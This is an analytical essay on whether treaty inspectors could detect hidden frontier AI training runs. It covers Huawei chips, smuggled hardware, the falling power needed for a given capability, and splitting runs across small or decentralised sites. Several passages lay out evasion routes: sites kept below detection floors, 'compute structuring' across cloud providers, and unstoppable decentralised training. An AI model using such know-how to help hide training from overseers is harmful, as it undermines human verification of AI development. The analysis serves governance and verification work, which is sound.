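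A cluster that needs more floor space doesn't necessarily need a new building. Some of Huawei's equipment can run in older data centres that can't take Nvidia's newest racks. *从Atlas 950 SuperPoD真机首秀，看WAIC 2026释放的信号* (陶, 2026) describes an air-cooled system of up to 96 Ascend chips that fits standard cabinets in existing halls. For an inspector, the extra power is a more dependable clue than the extra floor space.

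### CloudMatrix 384 against an Nvidia rack

Huawei makes up for slower chips by connecting more of them. Its CloudMatrix 384 joins 384 Ascend 910Cs into one system, with 12 racks of chips and four of network switches. The table compares it with Nvidia's GB200 NVL72 rack.

| | GB200 NVL72 | CloudMatrix 384 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | 72 | 384 | 5.3 |
| Racks | 1 | 16 | 16 |
| 16-bit speed, million billion FLOP/s | 180 | 300 | 1.7 |
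| IT power | 145 kW | 559 kW | 3.9 |

Huawei's system is faster than Nvidia's rack, but for the same computing speed it uses 2.3 times the power and nearly ten times the racks. Matching one Nvidia rack would take about 230 Huawei chips, ten racks and 335 kW. SemiAnalysis's original article, *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384* (Patel, Nishball and Xie, 2025), gives a slightly higher power ratio of 2.5. Epoch AI's figures for working sites show a similar gap between Huawei's Horinger site and sites with Nvidia's Blackwell chips.

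At frontier size, the penalty makes a site very large. Huawei has announced a cluster of more than 520,000 Ascend 950DTs, which would match about 265,000 H100s in 8-bit speed. At 100 kW per cabinet, it would need around 1,200 MW of facility power. Abilene uses about the same amount of power but has nearly four times the computing speed. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei unveils Atlas 950 SuperCluster* estimates that the computers would cover 64,000 square metres, not counting power rooms or cooling plant.

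### Weaker software and more frequent failures

A Huawei cluster may not reach the 40% utilisation assumed above, because Huawei's software for programming its chips is much less mature than Nvidia's. According to Epoch AI, DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's Ascend chips but couldn't complete a run, even with help from Huawei engineers, and went back to Nvidia chips.

DeepSeek also found that the 910C delivers 60% of the H100's performance when running finished models, according to Tom's Hardware's *DeepSeek research suggests Huawei's Ascend 910C delivers 60% of Nvidia H100*. The 910C's rated 16-bit speed is 79% of the H100's. If training fell short of the rated speed by the same proportion, utilisation would drop from 40% to about 30%, and the 10^26 run would need 54,000 chips and 103 MW.

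Huawei has done better with its own models. In 2025 its engineers reported training Pangu Ultra MoE, a 718-billion-parameter model, at 30% utilisation on about 6,000 Ascend chips, and an earlier Pangu model with a simpler design at more than 50% on 8,192 chips. Huawei had an interest in making its chips look good, but 30% is within the range that Denain and Wu assume for Nvidia's H800. An older test also suggests that Huawei's chips can perform well on a task its engineers have tuned them for. TechInsights reported that the first Ascend 910 reached about 90% of the A100's score at training a small image-recognition model in clusters of 512 chips, although the Ascend's peak speed was up to 20% lower.

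The software penalty therefore depends a lot on who does the work. A secret state project could probably call on Huawei's best engineers, so an inspector shouldn't assume it would fail as DeepSeek did.

Clusters with more chips also fail more often. At the rate Meta recorded while training Llama 3, a cluster of 12,900 B200s would stop about every four hours, one of 41,200 Ascend 910Cs every 75 minutes, and one of 257,000 V100s every 12 minutes. This assumes all the chips are equally reliable. The 910C cluster would also contain around 740,000 optical transceivers, which turn electrical signals into light for the network and can fail too.

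### Cheap power, stockpiles and smuggled chips

China has plenty of electricity for inefficient chips. Patel and colleagues write that it has added as much capacity since 2011 as the entire American grid has. At full power for 90 days, the 910C run would use about 96,000 megawatt-hours more than the 16-bit B200 run. That would cost $5.4 million at $56 per megawatt-hour, the 2025 price in some Chinese regions according to Tom's Hardware. The run's 107 CloudMatrix systems would cost about $880 million, based on Lockwood's figure of $8.2 million each. The extra electricity would therefore cost less than 1% as much as the hardware, but the site would still give off more than twice as much heat as the B200 site.

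Huawei has enough chips for a cluster of this size. It had deployed more than 1,000 systems built from 910Cs by September 2026, according to TechNode's *Huawei unveils what it calls the industry’s first NPO-based Ascend 960 supernode* (2026), so the run would need roughly a tenth of them. Most of these chips depended on foreign parts. Patel and colleagues estimated that TSMC had supplied enough dies for 1.05 million 910Cs, through an intermediary that got round American sanctions, and that Huawei had stockpiled enough memory for 1.6 million before export controls covered it.

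Epoch AI expects that stockpile to run out in 2026. It estimates that Chinese factories can supply enough high-bandwidth memory for only about 240,000 Ascend 950DTs this year. This severely limits how many frontier clusters China can build, but the 8-bit run in the table needs only 35,000 of those chips.

With smuggled Nvidia chips, the cluster might not have to be larger at all. Epoch AI estimates that at least 290,000 H100e were smuggled into China through 2025, at the low end of its range, which is enough for about nine 16-bit runs of 10^26 FLOP at once. China also bought chips legally before the controls tightened. A government that wanted to keep one secret site small could put its best chips there and use Huawei's in declared data centres.

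Projects outside China that can't buy Nvidia chips may be able to rent Huawei's. TechNode's *Huawei Cloud brings Ascend 950 AI computing service to overseas markets* (2026) reports that Huawei began offering Ascend 950 clusters to overseas customers on 30 November. A project that rents these clusters would have no data centre of its own for inspectors to find.

### How much export controls add, and for how long

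Export controls make a project that depends on Huawei's chips use 2.3 times as much power for a given run as it would with B200s in the same 16-bit format, or 3 to 5 times as much as with B200s training in 8-bit. Rubin chips would need about 10 MW for the 8-bit run at the efficiency Epoch AI projects for Abilene's new buildings, so Huawei's chips would need 6 to 9 times as much power as Rubin chips. A project with smuggled H100s needs about 1.8 times as much power as one with B200s in the same format, and a project with smuggled B200s needs no extra power.

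These factors shrink the largest run that inspectors could miss. With a detection floor of 10 MW, a hidden site using 910Cs could complete about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP in 90 days, while one using B200s in 8-bit could complete 5 to 6 × 10^25. But a run at MIRI's limit of 10^24 FLOP would need only 0.8 MW on 910Cs over the same period, and satellites can't reliably find a site that small.

Huawei's chips will probably trail Nvidia's by three to four years until at least 2030, according to Epoch AI, which expects Nvidia's lead in peak speed per chip to grow from about sevenfold to 17.5-fold next year. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* earlier described the gap as narrowing, from about tenfold in 2018 to threefold between the 910C and the B200. But the threefold figure overstates China's manufacturing ability, because TSMC made the dies for most 910Cs.

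Huawei's Ascend 960 should have twice the 8-bit speed of the 950, and Huawei plans to release the first version in early 2027, ahead of schedule. Epoch AI says the 960 uses the same manufacturing process as the 950, so most of the extra speed has to come from putting more silicon in each package, which probably also raises power use. TechNode reports that better optical links should save over 550 kW in a system of 4,096 chips. That is about 134 watts per chip, less than a tenth of what each 950DT draws.

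Faster chips have not always been more efficient. By the same method as the first table, Huawei's original Ascend 910, which TSMC made and which came out in 2019, did about 160 billion 16-bit FLOP per joule, more than the 950DT does according to Huawei's figures. A new Huawei chip could therefore reduce the number of racks a hidden cluster needs by much more than it reduces the cluster's power use.

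## How fast the power needed for a given capability falls

The power needed to train a model of a given capability falls every year, even though the largest training runs draw more and more. The speed of this decline determines how long a dangerous run stays too big to hide from inspectors.

### The largest runs keep growing

*Scaling Intelligence* (2025), a white paper by Epoch AI and the electricity research institute EPRI, found that the power drawn by frontier training runs had grown 2.2-fold a year and that the largest runs exceeded 100 MW. Training compute was growing four- to fivefold a year, but power grew more slowly because each year chips did more work per joule and runs got 26% to 50% longer. Dividing 4.5-fold compute growth by 1.4 for better chips and by 1.4 for longer runs gives 2.3-fold growth in power. Epoch AI expects run lengths to grow more slowly, which could raise power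 growth to 2.9-fold a year. It forecasts that the largest run of 2030 will draw 4,000 to 16,000 MW.

Newer figures are similar. According to Epoch AI's *AI energy use*, the record for IT power at a single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, a growth rate of 2.3-fold a year. Frontier training compute has grown fivefold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026.

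The evidence about sites is now better than the evidence about training runs. The largest known run is still the one for xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, which used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. If the fivefold trend had continued, somebody would have finished a run about ten times as large by now. A company may have done this without disclosing it, or companies may be using their new chips to run experiments and serve customers instead.

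### A formula for the shrinking run

A run's average power is its total FLOP divided by its length in seconds and by the FLOP it gets from each joule. Suppose that better training methods divide the compute needed for a fixed capability by *a* each year, and that newer chips multiply the FLOP per joule by *h*. If the run's length, utilisation and PUE stay the same, then after *t* years:

*power(t) = power now ÷ (h × a)^t*

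The power falls tenfold in 1 ÷ log₁₀(h × a) years. Older estimates put *h* at 1.6 and *a* at 3, so the power falls 4.8-fold a year. A run that needs 100 MW today would need 21 MW in a year and 10 MW in about a year and a half. For an owner who can't get new chips, *h* is 1, and the tenfold fall takes 2.1 years.

### Chips gain about 40% a year

According to Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024), leading AI chips have doubled their energy efficiency every two years, which makes *h* about 1.4. For a broader set of GPUs used in machine learning, the gain was 26% a year. *To Store or To Regenerate?* (2026), a study of the cost of storing and generating content, found that the energy Nvidia's data-centre GPUs use per 16-bit operation falls by 31% a year, which makes *h* about 1.45.

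The gains behind that average have slowed. In the study, the P100 of 2016 uses 14.14 joules per trillion operations, the A100 of 2020 uses 1.28 and the B200 of 2024 uses 0.44. Efficiency rose elevenfold in the first four years but less than threefold in the next four, so *h* has been only about 1.3 since 2020.

Those figures cover only the chips. For whole sites, Epoch AI's data show that record computing power has doubled every seven months and record IT power every ten months, which implies an *h* of about 1.4.

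Energy efficiency appears to improve faster if developers also switch to number formats with fewer bits. At each GPU's lowest supported precision, energy per operation falls by 42% a year, an *h* of 1.7. But the B200 already supports a 4-bit format, so developers can't keep halving the number of bits for much longer, and they benefit only if training works at such low precision. A value of 1.4 therefore seems more reasonable than the older 1.6. For a project limited to Huawei's chips, *h* may be close to 1.

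### How researchers measure algorithmic progress

The other factor, *a*, is much less certain. Researchers commonly estimate it from published models in two ways. One is to choose a score on a benchmark (a standard test for AI models), find each model that reached it with less training compute than any earlier model, and fit a line through those models. The line's slope gives the yearly fall in the compute needed to reach that score. The other is to fit an equation that relates performance to compute and release date across many models.

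The older figure of 3 comes mainly from the second method. In 2024, Anson Ho and colleagues analysed language models from 2012 to 2023 and found that the compute needed for a given performance had halved about every eight months. They studied only pre-training, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. They also assumed that all developers had equally good methods at any given time. Ho now calls that assumption "clearly false" in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), and accepts an argument by Parker Whitfill that the true growth rate might be up to nine times slower. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker later made their own estimate, which was also threefold a year.

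Most other recent estimates are higher. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which Ho also worked on, puts models tested on different benchmarks on one scale. Its main method gives a sixfold fall each year. A second method, which looks for newer models that matched older ones with less compute, gives a median of about tenfold. Individual results from this second method range from twofold to 400-fold, and the paper describes it as "quite unreliable".

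The highest estimate comes from Aaron Scher, a lead author of MIRI's draft treaty. Scher (2025), in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, combined Epoch AI's compute estimates with scores on an index of ten benchmarks and fitted lines at a dozen score levels. The compute needed fell 16-fold a year on the median line, and 57-fold on an average of the levels weighted by Scher's judgement. Scher expected a 20-fold fall the following year, with an 80% interval from 2-fold to 200-fold.

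The individual lines range from 2-fold to 30,000-fold a year. The steepest line covers only seven months and starts with xAI's Grok 3. A reader objected that xAI had used a huge amount of compute to make up for inefficient methods, so almost any later model would look much more efficient. Scher repeated the analysis without Grok 3 and Meta's Llama 3.1. The median stayed at 16-fold and the weighted average fell to 44-fold. The reader then withdrew the claim that those two models drove the result.

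The reader still thought Scher's figures were too high, partly because newer models are more likely to have been tuned for the benchmarks, but agreed that threefold was too low. V3.2-Exp, released by the Chinese company DeepSeek in September 2025, reached a high score on the index with an estimated 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP. The reader expected some model to match it within a year with about 3 × 10^23 FLOP. For a 90-day run on H100s, that would cut the facility power needed from about 2.4 MW to 0.2 MW.

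Developers have also matched frontier models with less compute in some well-known cases. DeepSeek came close to o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, within months. GPT-5 came out a month after Grok 4 and performed about as well, with between a fifth and an eighth of the training compute, depending on the estimate. A fivefold saving in one month works out to 244 million-fold a year, but OpenAI had probably already been more efficient than xAI, so a yearly rate based on two models can be very misleading.

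A comparison over a longer period gives a lower rate. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, released in 2025, used about as much training compute as GPT-3 did in 2020 but scored much higher on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. Ho calculates from this a yearly gain of two- to fivefold.

### Gains that appear only at large scale

Gundlach and colleagues found that much of the progress since 2012 appears only in large runs. In the current version of their paper, they estimate a total gain of 3,360-fold from 2012 to 2023, or about 2.1-fold a year, for runs of the size typical in 2023. For tiny runs of 10^16 FLOP, the gain may have been only 20-fold, or about 1.3-fold a year, which is slower than chips improved.

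The 3,360-fold figure is an extrapolation. The experiments with LSTMs, the older design, used less than 10^17 FLOP each, and the paper extends the trend to runs of 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, more than 100,000 times as large. Over that range, a small error in the trend's slope would change the figure greatly.

The more important result is that the measured rate of progress depends on the baseline. When Gundlach and colleagues compare modern Transformers with LSTMs, using the larger budget of each successive year, the Transformers' advantage grows by about 63% a year. Compared with simpler Transformers, the same models have a constant twofold advantage, so the rate of progress is zero. The advantage over LSTMs grows because developers spend more, even if nobody invents anything.

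That kind of progress doesn't reduce the compute needed to reach a fixed capability. Once developers have switched to Transformers, the compute needed for an ability they have already reached stays the same until somebody finds a better method or better data. An estimate of *a* that includes the effect of growing budgets would therefore overstate the danger of hidden clusters.

Scher's lines avoid this problem because they track the compute needed for a fixed score. They fall much faster than 2.1-fold a year. Better data could explain part of the difference. Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* studied the NanoGPT speedruns, a contest to train a small language model to a set standard as quickly as possible. With the data and model size fixed, progress was only about 1.6-fold a year.

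Ho also suspects that data matters more than new designs. At tenfold a year, the nearly six years between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 would imply a millionfold gain, which Ho finds hard to believe because the two models' designs are so similar. Between the two models, developers replaced raw web pages with carefully filtered and often machine-written text. Better data would also explain how models kept improving over the past year without much growth in training compute. Ho's best guess for *a*, counting all stages of training, is still 10, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50.

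### Distillation and reinforcement learning

Some of these savings depend on an existing model. In distillation, a developer trains a small "student" model on the output of a larger "teacher". DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of its teacher's performance with 3% of the training compute. Estimates of *a* usually count only the student's compute, so distillation looks like it cuts compute more than 30-fold, even though somebody had to train the teacher first.

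For a treaty, it therefore matters whether anyone has already trained a dangerous model. If nobody has, a hidden project has no dangerous model to distill, and estimates of *a* that include distilled models are too high for that project. If a dangerous model exists and the project can get enough of its output, a saving like DistilBERT's would immediately cut a 100 MW run to about 3 MW. Nobody has shown that distillation saves that much for frontier models.

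Reinforcement learning has also greatly reduced the training compute needed for a given capability. Developers use it to train reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Ho and Berg estimated in 2025 that the early reasoning models' gains on science and mathematics tests were equivalent to those from using about ten times as much training compute. This reduction is partly offset because a reasoning model uses more compute for each answer.

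The power needed also falls less than the FLOP, because reinforcement learning uses chips less efficiently. Suppose a new run needs a tenth of the old run's operations, half of them for reinforcement learning at 10% utilisation and the rest at the old run's 40%. It would still need a quarter of the old run's chip time.

### When a 100 MW run fits into 10 MW

The table applies the formula to a capability that takes 100 MW in December 2026. The slow and fast rows combine the low and high published values for chips with the two ends of Ho's interval.

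| Assumption | *h* | *a* | Falls to 10 MW | Falls to 1 MW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 1.26 | 2 | Mid-2029 | Late 2031 |
| Gundlach and colleagues' rate | 1.4 | 2.1 | Early 2029 | Early 2031 |
| Older estimates | 1.6 | 3 | Mid-2028 | Late 2029 |
| Older estimates, no new chips | 1 | 3 | Early 2029 | Early 2031 |
| Ho's best guess | 1.4 | 10 | Autumn 2027 | Autumn 2028 |
| Ho's best guess, no new chips | 1 | 10 | Late 2027 | Late 2028 |
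| Fast | 1.7 | 50 | Mid-2027 | Late 2027 |

Each row assumes that the power needed to repeat today's 100 MW result falls by a constant factor each year. It would reach 1 MW in about a year at the fastest rate and in five years at the slowest. At Ho's best guess, repeating the result would take 7 MW a year from now, while the power needed for the newest frontier run would have risen from 100 MW to about 220 MW.

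A 10 MW site is about the smallest that inspectors can find with satellites or utility records under good conditions, and satellite images can't reliably reveal a 1 MW site. So a training run that inspectors could find fairly easily today might, in one to five years, need too little power to be found by a satellite search.

Repeating Grok 4's training run on B200s in 8-bit arithmetic would take 80 to 95 MW for 90 days. If *a* has been 10 since July 2025, matching its capability with today's methods would take about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, or 3 to 4 MW over the same 90 days. If *a* has been only 2, it would take 30 to 36 MW.

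Forecasts of more than two or three years deserve much less trust. Scher's longest trend line covers less than two and a half years, and no one knows whether the power needed for a single capability can keep falling for much longer than that. In *The Closing Window*, a MIRI paper about how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, Barnett (2026) warns that controls on compute would probably become infeasible if one consumer graphics card could train a catastrophically dangerous model. A drop from 100 MW to 1 kW is five tenfold falls, which would take a little over four years at Ho's best guess and more than 12 in the slow case. Neither estimate is reliable enough to plan around, but a treaty meant to last for decades would need to allow for the possibility that power needs fall this far.

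### The price of using a model is a different number

The price of using AI models has also fallen quickly. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* reports that the price per token (a word or part of a word) fell more than tenfold at equal performance between April 2023 and March 2025, and faster for some tasks than others. This price doesn't measure the compute used to train the models, so it is not an estimate of *a*.

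The price of using an AI model can fall even if training it takes no less power. AI chips deliver 49% more performance per dollar each year, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, and competition pushes down profit margins. A developer can also reach the same capability by training a smaller model for longer than usual. The smaller model is cheaper to run but takes more compute to train, so the price falls while the power needed for training rises.

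*Price of Progress*, another 2025 paper by Gundlach and others, estimates how much of the fall in prices came from better algorithms. It uses only open models, to limit the effect of competition, and adjusts for the falling price of hardware. The remaining fall, which it attributes to algorithms, is about threefold a year.

*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) cites that result alongside the eight-month halving time from 2024 and a guess of about fourfold a year by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic. The agreement among the three supports an *a* of 3 less strongly than it seems to, because *Price of Progress* measured what it costs to use models, while the 2024 study measured what it takes to train them.

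Reductions in the computing needed to run a model matter to inspectors once a dangerous model exists. Barnett points out that a model trained on 10,000 or 100,000 GPUs can run on just a few. The weights of the best open models, the numbers that training produces, take up about a terabyte, which fits on one ordinary disk. A hidden site that obtained a finished model could run it with far too little power for any search to detect.

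### Whether a hidden project would keep up

The formula may exaggerate the danger, because a hidden project might not progress as fast as everyone else. For example, it may be unable to get new chips. At Ho's best guess for *a*, losing new chips delays each tenfold fall in power by less than two months, but if *a* is only 2.1, the delay is about a year. Controls on new chips therefore give inspectors the most extra time when algorithms improve slowly.

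A hidden project would slow much more if outsiders stopped publishing their research. Barnett argues that governments would probably have to restrict some AI research to restrain progress for more than a few months. Relatively few people can advance the frontier, so a state might struggle to recruit them secretly. Suppose a ban cut *a* from 10 to 1.5 and the project had no new chips. The power needed for its 100 MW run would then take nearly six years to fall to 10 MW, instead of one. But a ban can't undo published research, and Barnett classes algorithmic progress as almost impossible to reverse. If a ban starts later, inspectors will therefore have to find smaller clusters from the first day.

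The project could also do its own research. Gundlach and colleagues' results suggest that this would be hard on a small cluster, because the most valuable discoveries may look unimpressive until somebody tries them at large scale. The benefits of better data may be visible even at small scale.

AI itself could make up for a shortage of researchers. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, spending on coding agents by OpenAI's researchers has recently been doubling roughly every month, so AI is already doing a growing share of the work at one leading company. The regime Barnett describes would let people keep using existing models, so a hidden project could use them too. Ho thinks a shortage of compute would probably hold back even fully automated research, but still gives about a 15% chance that such research would produce a 100,000-fold gain in one year. A training run that had needed 100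 MW would then need only 1 kW, and searching for clusters by their size would be pointless.

Detection will improve too. Lowering the detection floor tenfold, for example from 10 MW to 1 MW, would give inspectors about ten more months at Ho's best guess and two and a half years in the slow case. Better sensors seem very unlikely to lower the floor tenfold every ten months. A treaty that gave inspectors access to utility records and chip sales could lower it a lot, but only once.

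The level of capability that counts as dangerous may also change, and could rise if defenders get better tools before attackers catch up. Open-weight models, which anyone can download, trail closed ones in hacking ability by six to seven months, according to Epoch AI, so companies and governments have some time to fix weaknesses first. Epoch's polls in June and September 2026 found no detectable increase in the share of American adults affected by cyber incidents after Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5. That is mildly reassuring about hacking, but the polls were only three months apart, and they provide little evidence about the risk of losing control of a superintelligent AI.

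The level at which a model becomes dangerous could also fall. Barnett counts a model as catastrophically dangerous if it can substantially help to develop a more dangerous one, even if it could do little harm itself. Letting a model work longer on each problem can make up for some missing training, so a smaller training run might be enough. A treaty that stopped frontier training would also keep defenders from getting better models while a hidden project kept improving its own.

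## Whether a run can be split into sites too small to find

Even if inspectors can find every site above 10 MW, a developer might train one model across many smaller sites. Until recently this was impractical, because chips training a model together needed very fast links. Newer methods need much less communication, but nobody has publicly used them to train a frontier model across small sites.

### Why the chips normally sit close together

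At each training step, the model processes a batch of text and the software computes a gradient, the direction in which to adjust every parameter to improve the model slightly. The simplest way to split this work among chips is data parallelism, in which each group of chips holds a full copy of the model and processes part of the batch. The groups must combine their gradients before any of them can start the next step.

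A gradient has as many numbers as the model has parameters. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters, so at 32 bits per number, one gradient takes up 2.7 terabytes. A run like DeepSeek's has about 235,000 steps. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) calculates that over a typical home connection, which uploads 60 megabits per second, exchanging one gradient would take eight days and the whole run would take 5,000 years. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026), a paper from Google, explains that in standard training, a single slow or broken chip can also hold up all the others.

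DiLoCo, short for "distributed low-communication", is a method that Google DeepMind researchers published in 2023. Each site trains its own copy of the model for many steps without contacting the others, then sends only the total change:

*Shared update = average over all sites of (model before − model after)*

The software averages the sites' updates, uses the average to adjust the shared model, and sends the result back to every site. If the sites communicate once every 100 steps instead of every step, traffic falls 100-fold. According to Epoch AI, performance fell only slightly with up to 500 steps between exchanges. Developers can reduce traffic further by compressing the updates.

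The copies drift apart between exchanges, though, and averaging them loses some of what each has learned. Epoch AI reports that going from one site to eight reduces performance as much as cutting the training compute by a third. If the loss kept growing at that rate, a run across 10,000 sites would need six times as much compute as a run at one.

Google's newer version seems to lose less. *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) reports that Google trained a 12-billion-parameter model across four American regions over links of 2 to 5 gigabits per second, which existing connections between data centres can supply. In a simulation with eight data centres, the bandwidth needed fell from 198 gigabits per second to 0.84. In tests on real models, the average benchmark score was 64.1%, compared with 64.4% for ordinary training. However, 12 billion parameters is small for a current model, and Google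 used its own data centres.

### Twenty-three sites and 4,800 km of fibre

Companies already split training between large buildings. Google did so for Gemini 2.5, and Nvidia has tested training between two data centres 1,000 km apart, according to Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* The article describes how a company could run a 10 GW cluster without finding that much power in one place. The company would divide the cluster among 23 sites near American gas power plants with spare capacity, and connect them with 4,800 km of optical fibre. In 100 days, the sites could complete a training run of 5 × 10^28 FLOP, 100 times the size of Grok 4's.

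These sites would combine their gradients after every batch, as in ordinary training, so the model would be just as good. Each batch would take about five seconds, so the sites would have to finish each exchange in a quarter of a second to lengthen the run by no more than 5%. A signal needs only 24 milliseconds to travel 4,800 km of fibre. The volume of data is much harder to handle than the distance, because Epoch AI assumes a model with 72 trillion parameters. Each link would need 30 times the capacity of MAREA, a major transatlantic cable. The network would still cost about $410 million, less than 1% of the cost of building the data centres.

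A frontier run therefore doesn't need a single enormous site. But the smallest of the 23 sites would have 300 MW, three times the cautious 100 MW floor for a search without leads. Connecting the sites would also require permits for thousands of kilometres of cable. Epoch AI expects companies to prefer single large campuses where they can get the power, since every extra link can fail and every extra site needs its own permits and skilled workers.

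### The largest models trained over the internet

Several projects have trained models over ordinary internet connections, using chips from many contributors. The table lists their training compute, estimated with the common rule of thumb of six FLOP per parameter per training token, except for Pluralis-8B, where the figure is the developer's own measurement.

| Model | Parameters | Tokens | Training compute, in FLOP |
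|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6 × 10^22 |
| Consilience | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | 2.9 × 10^23 |
| Covenant-72B | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 4.8 × 10^23 |
| Pluralis-8B | 8 billion | 500 billion | 3.1 × 10^22 |
| Orion-100B | 100 billion | 1.1 billion | 7 × 10^20 |

The largest of these runs trained Covenant-72B and was open to anyone with suitable chips, according to *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026). Contributors exchanged updates every 30 steps and compressed them 146-fold, from 288 gigabytes to about 2. The model scored 67.1% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam. Consilience, an earlier model trained over the internet, scored 24.2%, no better than guessing among four answers. Meta's Llama 2 70B scored 65.6% with nearly twice as much training text as Covenant-72B, but it dates from 2023, and developers have since learned a lot about choosing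 training text, so the comparison doesn't rule out that splitting the run made Covenant-72B worse.

Orion-100B has more parameters, but its developer stopped the run after about two days to save money. Cruz reports in *Orion-100B* that the chips trained about 65% as fast as they would have side by side.

In December 2025 Epoch AI found that the compute used in training runs over the internet had grown 600,000-fold since 2020, or about 20-fold a year, compared with fivefold a year at the frontier. If both trends held, internet runs would catch up with the frontier in about five and a half years. Internet runs don't seem to have kept up that pace in 2026. Epoch AI put the largest of them at up to 6 × 10^23 FLOP, so another year of 20-fold growth would have taken the record to about 10^25 FLOP. Covenant-72B, announced in March, did not exceed 6 × 10^23 FLOP, and the Pluralis-8B run, which *Agora*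 (2026) dates to May and June, used less than a tenth as much compute as Covenant-72B. The record depends on a handful of small organisations, though, so one slow year is weak evidence about the next.

The gap between internet training and frontier training depends on which frontier run is used for comparison. Grok 4, the largest run that Epoch AI lists, used about 1,000 times as much compute as Covenant-72B. The forum post *model size scaling in 2023 2031* gives a guess of 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP for the largest models of 2026, which would be about 2,700 times Covenant-72B's total. The gap may be much smaller for some leading models. According to *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), Anthropic has disclosed that most of its frontier models used no more than 10^26 FLOP, about 210 times Covenant-72B's total, though a reply notes that Anthropic's largest models may have used more.

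Epoch AI thinks frontier training over the internet is technically feasible but doubts that projects attempting it can gather enough chips this decade. It compares them with Folding@home, a volunteer project that simulated proteins and, at its peak, had enough computing speed for a run of about 2 × 10^25 FLOP in 100 days. A network with as much money invested in it as Bitcoin's could perform about 3 × 10^27 FLOP.

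Those comparisons concern how many strangers a project can recruit, and a project that advertises for contributors isn't hidden. A government with its own chips wouldn't need to recruit anyone. Epoch AI's doubts about supply therefore give little reassurance to an inspector worried about a state, while its optimism about the technology still applies.

Covenant-72B also doesn't show that splitting can hide a run that would otherwise be easy to find, because satellites probably couldn't have found its chips even in one building. *ImportAI 449* (2026) reports about 20 contributors with eight B200s each, and those 160 chips would draw 0.4 to 0.5 MW in total. The run was also less than half the size that MIRI's draft treaty would ban.

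### Distributed and decentralised training

Policy debates often confuse distributed training with decentralised training, which Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025) distinguish in *Distributed and Decentralised Training*. In distributed training, one organisation coordinates chips in several places, as OpenAI did for GPT-4.5. In decentralised training, many people contribute chips and no central organisation is in charge. A secret state project would be distributed, while Covenant-72B is closer to decentralised.

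Kryś and colleagues think both could make training harder to detect, but their most serious worry about decentralised training is that nobody could stop it. If the computers coordinate among themselves and replace any that drop out, a government has no owner it can order to stop and no single building it can close. No project had fully achieved this when they wrote, though some had made it a goal.

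Kryś and colleagues also warn about "compute structuring", in which a developer divides a run among several cloud companies so that each sees only a smaller job, much like splitting a bank deposit to avoid a reporting limit. The chips could all be in well-known data centres, so better satellites wouldn't help find the run. Cloud companies might notice the pattern if they compared their customers and data traffic, but Kryś and colleagues think work on customer checks and monitoring is moving too slowly.

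They still expect export controls to remain relevant, because training with less communication doesn't take less compute, and developers with the most chips will still have an advantage. Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, is more pessimistic about site-based rules. The paper's modeling suggests that developers could carry out runs above some legal thresholds using sites below the registration limit in MIRI's draft treaty, though at rising cost.

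### More sites give inspectors more chances

A 90-day run of 10^27 FLOP needs 325,000 H100s and roughly 600 MW whether the chips are in one building or sixty. The chips would cost roughly $10 billion at 2025 prices. If averaging the copies of the model wastes some of the training, the project needs more chips, power and money. Splitting the run therefore doesn't help hide the chips from someone tracking the world's supply.

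Splitting a run across sites also adds work. Each site needs its own power supply, cooling and maintenance, and more people learn about the project and might report it. The sites have to exchange data for months, which gives inspectors who find one of them a way to look for the rest.

Suppose inspectors have the same chance, *p*, of finding each site before the run ends, and finding one makes no difference to their chance of finding another. With *n* sites:

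*Chance of finding at least one = 1 − (1 − p)^n*

| Chance of finding each site | 2 sites | 10 sites | 60 sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.2% | 1% | 6% |
| 1% | 2% | 10% | 45% |
| 5% | 10% | 40% | 95% |
| 20% | 36% | 89% | Over 99.9% |

If the detection floor is 10 MW, a project that needs 600 MW would have to use at least 60 sites to keep each one at or below the floor. A single 600 MW site would be very hard to miss, so splitting could reduce the total risk of discovery if it made each site much harder to find. If each of the 60 sites independently had a 5% chance of being found, there would still be about a 95% chance of finding at least one and exposing the project. With a 1% chance per site, the project would go undetected about 55% of the time.

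The table overstates the inspectors' chances because it assumes that each site is found or missed independently. The sites would have the same owner and probably similar designs, so a method that fails at one may fail at all of them. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the inspectors' method doesn't work on such sites at all, and that if it does work, it has a 10% chance of finding each one. The average chance per site is still 5%, but the chance of finding at least one of 60 falls from 95% to about 50%.

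Satellites may also find almost no sites below a certain size, so having sixty small sites to look for could help little more than having one. Informants should remain useful at smaller sizes.

The advantage for inspectors also shrinks as the run needs less power. A 20 MW project would need only two sites of 10 MW, and a 5% chance of finding each would give inspectors about a 10% chance of finding at least one. With newer chips and Ho's best guess for algorithmic progress, a capability that takes 600 MW today would take about 43 MW a year later, which would need five sites instead of 60.

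Closing one site might not stop the run, because training can be designed so that the other sites carry on without it. Google simulated such a design in *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* as a way to cope with hardware failures. The 2.4 million simulated chips did useful work 40% of the time in one group, compared with 86% when divided into 16 groups that didn't wait for one another. But a single secret site is already evidence of a treaty violation, and its staff, equipment and network records could lead inspectors to the others.
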